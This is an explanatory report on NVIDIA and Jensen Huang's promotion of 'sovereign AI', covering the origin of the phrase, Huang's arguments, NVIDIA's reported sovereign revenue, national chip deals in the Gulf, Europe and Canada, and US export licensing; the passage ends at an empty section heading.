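# NVIDIA and Jensen Huang's campaign for "sovereign AI"

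## What did Huang say every country should do, and why?

NVIDIA, an American company, designs most of the chips that large AI systems run on. Since 2023 it has urged governments to build such systems at home from their own data, an idea it calls "sovereign AI". Jensen Huang, who co-founded the company and led it until November 2026, made the case in person in Paris, Dubai, Davos and Berlin. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford University policy brief (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), calls Huang and NVIDIA a primary driver of the term and a beneficiary of it.

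A model is a program that has learned its behavior from data. Engineers feed it examples and adjust its parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until its outputs are good. A large language model learns this way from text. Training a model and using it both take an enormous amount of arithmetic, usually done on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many small calculations at once and that NVIDIA first sold for video games. A data center is a building full of computers, with the power and cooling they need. Most organizations rent time in someone else's data center, which is called using the cloud. The few largest cloud providers, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. "Compute" means computing capacity.

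*What Is Sovereign AI?*, an explainer by Lee on NVIDIA's blog, defines sovereign AI as a nation's ability to produce AI "using its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks". The infrastructure includes both data centers and data, and the data part includes language models that local teams build from local texts so that the systems can handle local dialects and customs. Lee gave two ways to pay for it. A state-owned telephone company or utility can buy and run the machines, or a government can sponsor a local cloud firm that shares them among public and private users. This definition doesn't require a country to make its own chips, and the machines Lee named as examples, in France, Italy, India and Singapore, all contain NVIDIA's. Critics often use the term more strictly, to mean freedom from foreign control, and much of the later dispute comes from this difference in meaning.

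### Where the phrase came from

NVIDIA dates its work with governments to 2019, when it began a program called AI Nations to train engineers and support local developers. The phrase "sovereign AI" seems to have come later, and from outside NVIDIA. In *Exporting Autonomy, Importing Dependency*, Jang (2025) searched a news database and found the phrase first used on the British site WalesOnline on February 22, 2023.

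That day, two former British party leaders, Tony Blair and William Hague, published *A New National Purpose*, a joint plan for the British state. Blair and Hague (2023) asked the government to lead the development of "sovereign general-purpose AI systems" for use across public services, with supercomputers to support them. Hughes (2023) quoted their wish for "sovereign AI systems backed by supercomputing capabilities" that same morning in a report for The Independent, *Blair and Hague unite in push for new ‘digital IDs’*. The WalesOnline item therefore very probably concerned the same paper. If so, the phrase entered the press as a proposal about the British civil service, about nine months before Huang took it up in Paris.

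Blair and Hague's worry was somewhat different from the one Huang later described. They feared that Britain would be stuck behind the United States and China, and noted that it supplied only 1.3% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest supercomputers. They also mentioned Graphcore, a chip designer in Bristol, as a possible source of sovereign capability in AI chips. Their idea of sovereignty included chips, unlike NVIDIA's, which extends down only to the layer above them.

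Huang used the phrase "sovereign AI" in public on November 17, 2023, by video link to a conference in Paris. The host, Scaleway, is a cloud company owned by the French telecoms group iliad, and had just installed 1,016 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. When iliad's deputy chief executive, Aude Durand, asked about AI in Europe, Huang described a "second wave" caused partly by the spread of AI into industries such as biology and manufacturing. The other cause, according to NVIDIA's published account, was an awareness that "every region and every country" had to build its own sovereign AI. Huang praised Europe's expertise and startups, then told the audience that it had to get the computing infrastructure going.

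Four days later, Colette Kress, NVIDIA's chief financial officer, presented the idea to investors. She said many countries were "awakening to the need to invest in sovereign AI infrastructure", and described national computing capacity as a "new economic imperative" and the market for it as "a multi-billion-dollar opportunity over the next few years". The Stack, a technology news site, attributed the first remark to Huang, but MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q3 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* shows that all three were in Kress's prepared remarks. A minute or so earlier, she had warned that new American export rules would sharply cut sales to China and some other destinations, which had accounted for 20% to 25% of data center revenue, and had said that growth in other regions would more than make up for the decline.

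Huang discussed the subject on the same call while answering an analyst, which may explain the mix-up. According to Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA Corporation (NASDAQ:NVDA) Q3 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*, he said countries now saw that they had to keep their own data and culture and develop their own AI, and that "surely every major country" would end up with its own AI cloud. VentureBeat's *Why countries are in a race to build AI factories* quotes a sharper version, in which countries must not export their knowledge and culture for somebody else to "resell AI back to them". Unlike Kress, who had talked about growth and innovation, Huang talked about culture and who gets paid for it.

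By February 1, 2024, Huang was describing each country's data as a "natural resource" that "should be refined and produced for their country." He made the argument to Bloomberg Television during a visit to Canada, naming India, Japan, France and Canada as countries already discussing the matter. He was also open about the commercial side, and his forecast supplied the headline of Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Nations Seeking Own AI Systems Will Raise Demand* (2024). He explained that nearly all of the computing market had so far been in the United States, with a much smaller part in China, but that generative AI would reach "literally every single country".

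### The Dubai conversation

Huang's best-known statement came on February 12, 2024, at the World Governments Summit in Dubai, an annual meeting of officials that drew more than 4,000 delegates that year. Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for artificial intelligence, opened their conversation on stage by asking how many GPUs seven trillion dollars would buy. Huang answered that it would apparently buy all of them, then warned governments not to estimate future costs from today's prices, because computers keep getting faster. By his count, NVIDIA had advanced AI computing by a factor of a million in ten years.

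Not quite satisfied, Al Olama asked whether the need to keep investing to stay at the cutting edge would divide the world into those who can afford GPUs and those who cannot. Huang replied that a technology that improves a million times without costing a million times more has been "democratized", and that the cost of buying a supercomputer was now "really negligible", according to *Full Interview*, a transcript of the session.

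This is true of a fixed amount of computing, but Al Olama had asked about keeping up, and the leading models use more computing every year. Blair and Hague had said that the computing used by the most capable models doubled every five to six months. At six months, demand grows about a million times in a decade, which cancels the gain that Huang described. At five months, it grows about 17 million times, and the cost of keeping up still rises.

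Huang said that a new industrial revolution had begun, that it produced intelligence, and that "every country needs to own the production of their own intelligence". This was his reason for sovereign AI. He argued that a country should refine its own data and own the result because the data "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history". "You cannot allow that to be done by other people," he added. Taipei Times (2024) summarized the motives as economic potential and the protection of culture. Al Olama said that the UAE completely subscribed to the vision and was already building language models.

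The minister next asked Huang which single use of AI he would focus on if he were president of a developing nation with a relatively small GDP. Huang said the first thing was to build the infrastructure for AI, just as a country builds farms for food and generators for energy. He said: "It is not that costly. It is also not that hard." Some companies liked to mystify the subject, he said, but the machines were computers that anyone could buy off the shelf and install, and every country already had the expertise. He then named a use, which was to put the nation's language and cultural data into its own large language model.

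Huang gave no price. His examples were Core42 of Abu Dhabi and Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, both working on Arabic, and they are not very useful to a government with a small budget. Whether the advice is sound for a poor country depends heavily on the size of the model and how much of the work starts from scratch, neither of which Huang discussed. *NVIDIA CEO*, Caulfield's write-up of the talk for the company, included the line about cost but left out the comparison with farms and generators.

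Two of Huang's later remarks are in slight tension with his main argument. Asked about regulation, he said that certain interests wanted to scare people about AI so that everyone else would leave the work to them. He considered the most important event of the past year to be the release of Llama 2, a model from the American company Meta whose trained parameters anyone could download and adapt. (Al Olama praised Falcon, the UAE's own model, and Huang agreed that it was excellent.) When Al Olama asked whether AI would go on depending on GPUs, Huang named the chips that Google, Amazon and Microsoft were making for themselves and said that only NVIDIA's were available to everybody, in every cloud and in private data centers. A country could therefore start from a foreign model and rent the chips, which makes it unclear what exactly it had to own.

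### The argument in steps

Huang never set the case out formally. Put together from the November 2023 call, the Bloomberg interview and the Dubai talk, it runs roughly like this:

1. A country's data is a natural resource.
2. A model that learns from this data carries the country's language, culture and common sense.
3. Whoever refines the data keeps the value that comes out of it, and the control.
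4. The infrastructure for refining it is affordable, and every country has the skills to run it.
5. So every country should own the production of its own intelligence.

Step 2 is about culture. Steps 1 and 4 are economic, as is the half of step 3 about value. The other half, about control, is the security argument: who can switch the system off, read what people type into it, and decide how it answers. Huang said the least about security. In Dubai, his only sentence on it was the one about not letting other people do it.

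Most of these steps would hold for a country that owned no chips. If data is a resource, it is one regardless of where the processors are. Building a model that works well in Swahili takes Swahili text, people who know the language and enough computing time. A team in Nairobi could rent that time from a cloud company and own the finished model outright. Downloadable models make this easier, since the team can train an existing one further on its own texts. Huang used this point himself at Davos in January 2026, when he told governments that open models had made national AI feasible, according to *Jensen Huang Urges Nations to Build Sovereign AI to Protect Culture* (2026). The point supports step 4, and it also means a country needs less hardware.

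It is less clear who gets the value. Most of it should go to whoever owns the model and sells the service, with a share going to the landlord as rent. Whether buying GPUs is cheaper than renting them depends mainly on how busy the buyer can keep them. The comparison with a natural resource is also shaky. Unlike a barrel of oil sold abroad, a newspaper archive copied abroad is still at home, and its owner can train another model on it. The claim that the refiner keeps the value works best for data that a country can withhold, such as hospital or tax records, and poorly for text on the open web.

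The remaining reason is control, and owning the hardware does help with that. A foreign cloud provider can cut off service, and its government may be able to demand the data. A country with its own machines on its own soil is much less exposed to both risks, though it will still have to buy the next generation of chips from the same supplier. Step 4 doesn't add to the case for owning hardware, because being able to afford something is no reason to buy it. If "own the production" means "buy and run your own GPUs", then the conclusion depends mostly on half of one premise. The case is a good deal stronger if the phrase means "have a model of your own, made from your own data", but a rented cloud may be enough for that.

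### How the pitch changed

The product NVIDIA offered countries to own was the "AI factory", which Lee describes as a data center where "data comes in and intelligence comes out". Governments could now order a product for the kind of production Huang had talked about in Dubai. Meinhardt and colleagues contrast it with the company's earlier business of selling components. The buyer gets computing hardware, networking, software and energy systems in one ready design, which in some cases can be running in as little as 90 days. National telephone companies are often the local partner.

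In June 2025, Huang promoted this offer in European capitals, sharing stages with the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron. He now emphasized national control, which mattered to this audience. *Nvidia 'Sovereign' AI Goals at Odds With Reality* (Laurent, 2025), a skeptical Bloomberg column, described a vision of data centers that would supply computing within national borders and replace dependence on dominant foreign technology firms. Laurent thought the concept might win a prize for irony, since Nvidia is itself a dominant foreign technology firm.

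At Davos in January 2026, Huang again asked countries to build on their language and culture. Lokmat Times' *Jensen Huang on AI* (2026) reports that he compared AI with electricity and transport as basic national infrastructure. But his claim about ownership was getting softer. In Dubai he had said that every country needed to own the production. On the earnings call for fiscal 2026, the accounting year that ended that month, he predicted only that "every country will build and operate some parts of its AI infrastructure", as Lokmat Times quoted him.

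On the call of May 20, 2026, Huang no longer gave culture as a reason for sovereign AI. Explaining to analysts why NVIDIA should grow faster than the hyperscalers' spending, he grouped sovereign AI clouds with regional cloud companies, industrial sites and businesses that keep computers on their own premises. In *NVIDIA Q1 FY2027*, the industry analyst Patience (2026) paraphrased the working definition as places where delay, reliability or regulation makes a public hyperscaler cloud impractical or politically unacceptable. Huang's example was a chip fabrication plant, where connecting to a cloud provider "doesn't make any sense". That is a sensible reason to keep computers on site, but it has nothing to do with nationhood, and a foreign company's factory would meet the definition as well as a ministry would. Patience noted that people in policy circles use the term more broadly, up to independence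 from every outside supplier, including NVIDIA.

NVIDIA also changed the wording on its website. By August 2026 it had retitled its account of the Dubai talk from "Every Country Needs Sovereign AI" to "Every Country Needs AI" and replaced "sovereign AI" in the text with "AI adapted for each country". NVIDIA's *How Nations Are Deploying AI for Strategic Priorities* opens almost word for word as Lee's explainer did, except that "control their own data" has become "protect and use their data". NVIDIA gave no reason on either page. Other posts on the same blog still use the old phrase, so it would be a mistake to read too much into the edits, but they are in line with Huang's own statements that year.

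Huang gave his last big speech on the subject as chief executive in Berlin on October 21, 2026, to about 3,000 developers, analysts and journalists. ABC News' *Nvidia CEO encourages Europe's lagging AI sector* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States 75%. To help Europe build faster, Huang presented a ready-made computing center that arrives in a box like a shipping container. He said it cuts the time needed to set up a data center from months to days. He also said NVIDIA had invested $10 billion in European startups and partners over the past year. The partners he kept naming were manufacturers, including Siemens, Mercedes-Benz and Audi. He told the audience that "every company in the future will be an AI company," whereas two years earlier, in Dubai, he had made that sort of statement about every country.

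NVIDIA announced Huang's resignation as president and chief executive on November 12, 2026. Kerravala (2026) reported in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that Kress was interim chief executive and still finance chief. The company does not plan to bring Huang back as chief executive, according to Euronews' *Nvidia beats forecasts and rules out Huang’s return as CEO* (2026).

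## How much does NVIDIA earn from sovereign AI, and what does it count?

NVIDIA's revenue from sovereign AI was more than $30 billion in FY26, which ended on January 25, 2026. That was about 14% of the company's total revenue of $215.9 billion, and more than triple the previous year's amount. Colette Kress, NVIDIA's CFO, gave analysts the figure a month after the year ended, without a breakdown. Her later remarks suggest that much of the money comes from private cloud companies, and that governments themselves buy a good deal less than one might expect from the name.

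### The figures so far

NVIDIA gives its sovereign AI figures mainly on quarterly earnings calls, sometimes in dollars and sometimes only as growth rates.

| Call | Period | What NVIDIA said | Forecast or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Next few years | A multi-billion-dollar opportunity | Forecast |
| May 2024 | FY25 | Close to the high single-digit billions, "from nothing the previous year" | Forecast |
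| August 2024 | FY25 | Low double-digit billions | Forecast |
| August 2025 | FY26 | Over $20 billion, more than double FY25 | Forecast |
| February 2026 | FY26 | Over $30 billion, more than triple FY25 | Result |
| February 2026 | Long run | Growth at least in line with the AI infrastructure market | Forecast |
| May 2026 | First quarter of FY27 | Up more than 80% on the year, with nearly 40 countries served | Result |
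| August 2026 | Second quarter of FY27 | More than tripled on the year, up 35% on the quarter | Result |
| November 2026 | Third quarter of FY27 | Nearly tripled on the year | Result |

This section has no reported figure for FY25, but later figures imply a ceiling. If sovereign AI revenue more than tripled to a little over $30 billion, it was about $10 billion or less in FY25, at most 8% of NVIDIA's total revenue that year. The May 2024 forecast therefore held up well, while the higher one from August 2024 was barely met, if at all.

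In FY26, by contrast, NVIDIA's sovereign AI revenue beat its forecast. With five months of the year left, Kress said on NVIDIA's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the company was "on track" for over $20 billion, and it ended up with 50% more than that. Its total revenue in the next quarter beat the forecast by only about 6%. Perhaps "over $20 billion" was a cautious minimum, or some very large orders came late. NVIDIA may also have begun to count more of its customers as sovereign.

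Judging by the May 2026 figure, sovereign AI probably grew more slowly than NVIDIA's data center business as a whole, whose revenue rose 92% that quarter. By August, sovereign AI revenue was up more than 200% on the year, while NVIDIA's total revenue roughly doubled. In November, sovereign AI revenue nearly tripled, but the only source for that figure is a Chinese financial site's summary of the earnings call, 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026). NVIDIA reported that data center revenue as a whole rose 110%.

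The May and August results are hard to reconcile. Suppose sovereign AI brought in $100 in the first quarter of FY26. Growth of 80% makes that $180 a year later, and another 35% makes it $243 in the second quarter of FY27. If $243 is more than triple the amount of a year earlier, sovereign revenue must have fallen from $100 to below $81 between the first and second quarters of FY26, while Kress was telling investors it was rising. That could have happened, since a few big orders can make quarterly sales very uneven. A change between May and August 2026 in who counts as sovereign could also explain the mismatch.

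### Where the number sits in the accounts

NVIDIA (2026) divided its FY26 revenue by product market into data centers ($193.7 billion), gaming, professional visualization, and cars and robots. Sovereign AI is not listed separately, and the income statement has a single revenue figure for the whole company. The $30 billion is management's own count of revenue from certain customers, and very probably no auditor checks it.

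In May 2026, NVIDIA (2026) began splitting its data center revenue into two customer groups. "Hyperscale" covers the public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, and "ACIE" (AI clouds, industrial and enterprise) covers everyone else. AI clouds, which NVIDIA also calls "neoclouds", are smaller companies that rent out GPUs, often within one country or region. Hyperscale brought in about $38 billion that quarter and ACIE about $37 billion. Sovereign buyers are grouped with carmakers, banks and drug companies in ACIE, so the new split doesn't make sovereign spending any easier to see.

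In August, Kress told analysts that ACIE would represent "roughly half of our data center business", which Fortune (2026) described as a rebuttal to the claim that AI is a bubble. The actual figures were $49 billion for hyperscale, up 13% on the quarter, and $40 billion for ACIE, up 25%, according to NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Those growth rates imply that the previous quarter's revenue was about $43 billion for hyperscale and $32 billion for ACIE, whereas the figures given in May were $38 billion and $37 billion. The total is the same, but about $5 billion has moved from ACIE to hyperscale.

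The most likely explanation is that NVIDIA reclassified one or more large customers over the summer. On the new basis, ACIE made up 43% of data center revenue in the first quarter and 45% in the second. Its share in the third was 44%, based on the $60 billion and $47 billion that 东方财富网 reports. "Roughly half" slightly overstates these shares. The reclassification wouldn't prove that the sovereign count changed too, but NVIDIA's customer categories clearly changed that year.

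### Who counts as sovereign?

The buyer could be a ministry, a state-backed company, a national telephone operator or a private AI cloud. Kress gave no rule for classifying these buyers, so her examples are the best guide to what NVIDIA counts as sovereign AI.

In August 2025, Kress mentioned two public projects: Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer for research on drugs and climate, and a European Union plan to spend €20 billion on 20 AI factories. Even if the EU had spent all of that money on NVIDIA's products in one year, the total would have been less than $30 billion.

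A year later, she said that NVIDIA's sovereign business came "primarily through the regional neoclouds". She named Firebird in Armenia, Cassava Technologies in Africa, Yotta and Neysa in India, Firmus in Australia and YTL AI Cloud in Malaysia, among others. She explained that a country can give land and power directly to a regional cloud company "in ways it never would to a foreign hyperscaler". Her idea of sovereignty was very broad, as she also cited Noetra, which she called Japan's national AI company, and, in the next sentence, LG and Hyundai, two South Korean industrial groups.

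Kress said that the growth in FY26 came mainly from "customers based in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore, and the UK". She also expects countries to spend on AI in proportion to their GDP, but the list does not follow that pattern so far. Germany, Japan and India are missing, although their economies are much larger than those of the Netherlands and Singapore. The Dutch state's purchases can't easily explain the Netherlands' place on the list. The list may instead reflect where AI cloud companies are based, since Nebius has its headquarters in Amsterdam and Nscale has its own in London. Kress named both in August as AI clouds that NVIDIA had helped to build.

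If the Netherlands is on the list because of Nebius's orders, then "sovereign AI" includes GPUs that a private company buys to rent to any paying customer. Those customers include hyperscalers, which Kress said had been buying capacity from AI clouds to supplement their own. A sale that NVIDIA counts as Dutch or British sovereign AI could therefore end up serving an American cloud company.

Invoices sent to Singapore made up 22% of NVIDIA's revenue in the second quarter of FY26, or about $10 billion, because many customers handle their billing there. But NVIDIA said that over 99% of the data center compute revenue billed there was for customers based in the United States. That leaves at most about $100 million for customers based elsewhere. Singaporean customers among the top five must have received their invoices in another country or bought most of their machines in other quarters. Neither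 the billing address nor the customer's home country shows where the machines run.

The Gulf states are not on the list, although both examples Huang gave in Dubai came from the Gulf. Kress named only the main contributors, so the Gulf states may well have bought something in FY26. Shipments there also needed American export licenses, which customers in France or Canada did not have to wait for.

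The $30 billion therefore looks more like sales to local AI companies outside the United States and China than sales to governments. The two overlap, because a government can be an AI cloud company's customer, landlord or shareholder, but NVIDIA's figures don't show by how much.

### Why NVIDIA wants these buyers

NVIDIA said the top five cloud companies accounted for a little over half of its data center revenue in early 2026. Several of them, including Google and Amazon, design their own chips, which could reduce what they buy from NVIDIA. Kress described the rest of the market in August as "customers with no interest in designing their own custom silicon". A national AI cloud fits that description because it typically has no chip designers and needs a working system quickly.

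Such a buyer is also likely to buy the whole system from NVIDIA. Companies measure large data centers by their power supply, and one gigawatt is about the output of a nuclear reactor. The revenue NVIDIA can earn per gigawatt has grown from roughly $18 billion with its Hopper generation of chips to $40 billion with Vera Rubin, the generation that began shipping in August 2026, because the company now sells much more of the equipment around the GPU. A hyperscaler can design some of that equipment itself, but a new company in Armenia probably can't. Once the new company's engineers have written their code for CUDA, NVIDIA's software layer, changing supplier becomes costly.

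The other reason is China. It and the other restricted destinations once supplied up to a quarter of data center revenue. By the second quarter of FY27, China accounted for less than 1%, and NVIDIA excluded it from its forecasts for data center computing. Sovereign AI made up about 15% of data center revenue in FY26, so it has replaced much of the lost business, at least as a share of revenue.

Not all of the $30 billion is extra income, though, because NVIDIA is currently selling everything it can get made. Kress expects supply to remain the bottleneck until at least the end of FY28, and on November 17 she raised that year's growth forecast from 70% to 75% (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). If a government cancelled its order, a hyperscaler would probably buy the chips. Sovereign buyers are now mostly insurance for NVIDIA in case the hyperscalers cut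 their spending or switch to their own chip designs.

Having more customers only partly protects NVIDIA from a slump in American demand, because AI clouds rent capacity to hyperscalers and AI companies as well as to local users. According to 东方财富网, part of ACIE's third-quarter growth came from leading AI labs that had started to build their own data centers.

### How far NVIDIA pays its own customers

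Huang said NVIDIA had invested $10 billion in European startups and partners, and some of that money is likely to come back as sales. Kress estimated in August that AI companies around the world spend roughly 70% of their venture funding on compute. At that rate, about $7 billion would go to compute, much of which runs on NVIDIA's chips. This is a rough upper estimate, because some of the partners may be established manufacturers that spend their money differently from startups.

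Europe is a small part of a bigger investment program. NVIDIA spent $17.5 billion on shares in private companies in FY26, up from $1.5 billion the year before, and another $18.6 billion on private holdings in the following quarter. By August 2026, it had put nearly $50 billion into the leading AI labs. Kress acknowledged that some people would call its support for the labs "circular financing", meaning that a supplier's money returns to it as orders, but argued that the labs' demand is real and that the chips could go to other customers if a lab failed.

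NVIDIA has introduced an arrangement for AI clouds that matters more for sovereign AI. Lenders usually want a single tenant to commit to a data center's entire capacity for years before they finance the building. A young cloud company with many small customers can't offer that. NVIDIA therefore promises to pay for part of the capacity whether or not anyone uses it, and this guaranteed minimum persuades the lender. The cloud company then borrows, builds the data center and buys its GPUs. If it earns more than the minimum, NVIDIA takes a share of the extra rent.

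"We're not making loans," Kress said, stressing that independent lenders judge every project on its merits. The arrangement appeals to NVIDIA because, as she put it, "we get paid twice", once for the hardware and again from the rent. But if tenants don't come, NVIDIA has to pay for the use of machines it has already counted as sold. The risk is greatest where local demand is least certain, including in some of the countries Huang urged to build.

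东方财富网 reports that NVIDIA's guarantees of all kinds had reached $118 billion by November 2026, and that those for AI clouds are conditional. The total, which includes support for non-sovereign customers, is nearly four times what NVIDIA earned from sovereign AI in FY26.

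## What have governments bought, and who controls it?

The buyers in the five best-known sovereign AI deals were companies: G42 in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Humain in Saudi Arabia, Mistral in France, Deutsche Telekom in Germany and Telus in Canada. Some are close to their governments. The Saudi state owns Humain through its investment fund, the German state holds more than a quarter of Deutsche Telekom, and the UAE's national security adviser chairs G42. Unlike the European and Canadian buyers, the Gulf buyers had to wait for the United States government to allow the sale of their chips.

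The table separates what the parties announced from what was in place by late 2026. Most of the chips belong to Blackwell, NVIDIA's generation between Hopper and Vera Rubin. The GB300 is one of the most powerful Blackwell versions.

| Country and date | Announced | In place by late 2026 | Who owns it | Who runs it | Whose models | US license needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, May 2025 | 1 gigawatt at Stargate UAE; separately, up to 500,000 chips a year nationwide | Buildings for 200 megawatts; chip count unclear | G42 (site); chip ownership unclear | OpenAI and Oracle | Mainly OpenAI's | Yes, but waived for listed organizations since July 2026 |
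| Saudi Arabia, May 2025 | Several hundred thousand chips over five years | Unclear; US approval for up to 35,000 | Humain | Humain | Humain's Arabic model and customers' models | Yes |
| France, June 2025 | 18,000 Blackwell chips | Unclear; loan for 13,800 | Mistral | Mistral | Mistral's and customers' | No |
| Germany, June 2025 | 10,000 Blackwell chips | Nearly 10,000 | Deutsche Telekom | Deutsche Telekom | Customers' | No |
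| Canada, March 2025 | No firm number | One site open; chip count unclear | Telus | Telus | Customers' | No |

Germany is the only one of the five where the number of chips running is known to be close to the number announced.

### The Gulf deals

In May 2025, the American and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), work was starting on the first gigawatt, and G42 would lead a consortium with American partners. A week later, the partners named that first gigawatt Stargate UAE. G42 would build it, and the American companies OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Oracle (a cloud provider) would operate it. Stan (2026) gives a price of $30 billion in the headline *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*.

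A preliminary agreement from the same month would let the UAE as a whole import up to 500,000 of NVIDIA's best chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, and American companies that run data centers in the country would control the rest.

The hardware came slowly. The US first approved advanced chips for G42 in November 2025, allowing up to 35,000 GB300s or their equivalent, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews. That is about a third of G42's planned share for one year. In January 2026, G42's management still expected the first chips "within months". At roughly two kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, 35,000 chips would use about 70 of the 200 megawatts planned for Stargate's first stage.

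According to *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026), two buildings for those 200 megawatts were complete by early December 2026, but that doesn't show how many chips are inside. The count is firmer for Microsoft, an American hyperscaler, which said in November 2025 that its own chips in the UAE were equivalent to 21,500 A100s, an older NVIDIA chip.

War may also have changed the plan. In March 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, damaging two Amazon data centers in the UAE. A month later, Iran's armed forces published a video naming Stargate as a target, with a map showing it beside an air base used by American aircraft. Keeping computers inside a country is supposed to make it safer, but these sites were within range of Iranian missiles. Stan relays a Reuters report that the UAE now intends to build a network of smaller sites, some of them underground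 and ringed with air defenses. Reuters relied on six unnamed people and could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan or what it would cost.

Saudi Arabia launched Humain on May 12, 2025, and the company announced its deal with NVIDIA the next day. Humain planned data centers of up to 500 megawatts with several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s. Neither company gave a price. Humain has its own Arabic model, ALLaM, and has agreed to host computing for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In November 2025, the US approved up to 35,000 chips for Humain, the same number as for G42 and almost twice what the first stage required.

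By September 2026, Humain was planning more than six gigawatts, twelve times the original figure. It was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors and said that construction was on schedule, according to Al-Eqtisadiah, a Saudi newspaper. At about $40 billion of NVIDIA equipment per gigawatt, six gigawatts would require about $240 billion of equipment. The $2.5 billion would pay for about 1% of that, so the six gigawatts are best read as an ambition for now.

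### France, Germany and Canada

In June 2025, Mistral, a Paris company that develops large language models, announced its platform with NVIDIA, the first phase of which was to have 18,000 Blackwell chips. In March 2026, Mistral borrowed $830 million from a group of banks to put 13,800 GB300s in a data center south of Paris, which it expected to open by the end of June. It is unclear whether all the GB300s were running by late 2026.

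The loan works out at about $60,000 per chip, which gives a rough way to estimate the cost of deals with no stated price. At that rate, the 35,000 chips approved for Humain would cost about $2.1 billion, not far below the sum it was trying to raise. A year of the UAE's planned chip imports would cost about $30 billion, roughly what NVIDIA earned from all its sovereign customers in FY26.

Of the five deals, Mistral's comes closest to what Huang recommended in Dubai. Mistral, a French company, owns and runs the chips, trains its own models on them, and publishes some of those models for anyone to download. But the French state does not own the chips, and NVIDIA is both Mistral's supplier and one of its shareholders.

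In June 2025, Deutsche Telekom announced an "industrial AI cloud" for manufacturers with 10,000 Blackwell chips. It later put the investment at €1 billion, and opened the site in Munich in February 2026 with nearly all of the chips in place. Engineering firms rent it to simulate products and factories and to train robots, and a group of German research institutes is using part of it to train an open language model. A German company operates the system in Germany, but which models it runs or trains depends on who rents it.

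ComputerBase's *Nvidia GTC Berlin 2026* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the German government chose NVIDIA as its technology partner for industrial AI, aiming to catch up with the world's best in that field. This choice of partner adds no chips to the 10,000 in Munich.

Telus, one of Canada's large telephone companies, announced its "sovereign AI factory" in March 2025 and opened it that September in Rimouski, Quebec. Telus owns and runs the machines and promises customers that their data will stay in Canada. Customers bring their own models or adapt open ones. This is close to the telephone-company model in Lee's explainer, though Telus belongs to private shareholders. Without a firm chip count or price, it is hard to say how much the factory has added to Canada's computing capacity.

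South Korea's planned order was much larger. NVIDIA announced on October 31, 2025 that the government and four business groups would deploy more than 260,000 of its GPUs. The government would get up to 50,000, and Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver would get the rest.

### How a foreign buyer gets American permission

TSMC makes NVIDIA's most advanced chips in Taiwan, but American export law still applies to them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, administers it. A license application goes roughly like this:

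1. The seller checks the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and some groups need a license for advanced chips. Group D:5 contains countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Group D:4 contains countries that raise concerns about missile technology, including Saudi Arabia.
2. The exporter applies. This is usually the chip supplier, a server maker or an American cloud company. The foreign government can lobby and offer assurances, but it isn't the applicant.
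3. BIS consults the State, Defense and Energy departments. It can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions, such as a maximum number of chips, a list of permitted users, security measures and regular reports.
4. The chips arrive, but the controls continue. The buyer may need permission again to send them to another country, or even to hand them to another user in the same one.

An export license covers a set quantity, so any order beyond that quantity needs a new license. BIS can also revise, suspend or revoke a license without notice. It can block future shipments, though it can't turn off chips already running in Riyadh. A country cut off this way would keep its data center but gradually fall behind.

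Spare parts are a smaller problem, at least in normal times. An existing exception lets suppliers replace broken parts one for one, but not stockpile spares abroad. Controls also apply to some of the software and technical information that goes with the chips, so a stricter policy could affect support as well as hardware. In guidance dated May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told legitimate data center operators that they could keep using and servicing chips they already had, but only "until further notice".

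### How the UAE got chips without a license

In 2025, the US approved chip sales to two Gulf buyers, limiting each to 35,000 chips and requiring both to meet security and reporting conditions. According to ServerNews, the Emirati buyer, G42, had already made a bigger concession before its partnership with Microsoft, when it agreed with the US government to stop working with China in return for access to American technology. China's Huawei later tried to sell its own AI chips to the UAE. This gave the Emiratis another possible supplier, but buying from it could have lost them access to American chips.

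In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the UAE to group A:5, which gets the most favorable treatment, and replaced licensing with a list of approved recipients. The bureau's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) credits the UAE's support for American security interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the US military campaign against Iran. The UAE also reaffirmed a promise to match its domestic AI investments with investments in US AI infrastructure.

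The list, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), includes UAE government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*, press reports described the change too broadly. Everyone else in the UAE still needs a license for advanced chips, and the approval for government agencies doesn't cover state-owned corporations or government contractors. A company that wants to join the list must ask BIS. The US commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser.

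Unlike the American companies, Core42 and G42, the UAE's leading AI company, have a deadline. Their approval expires on April 6, 2027, and they must reapply to keep it if they have not become US companies by then. Becoming US companies would be the surest way to keep their access to chips, but the Federal Register does not define a US company for this purpose, so it is unclear whether moving their headquarters would be enough or American investors would have to take control.

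Saudi Arabia has no such list. Humain's suppliers still need a license for each batch of advanced chips, and a plan for six gigawatts would require very many chips.

### The rules in force since November 2026

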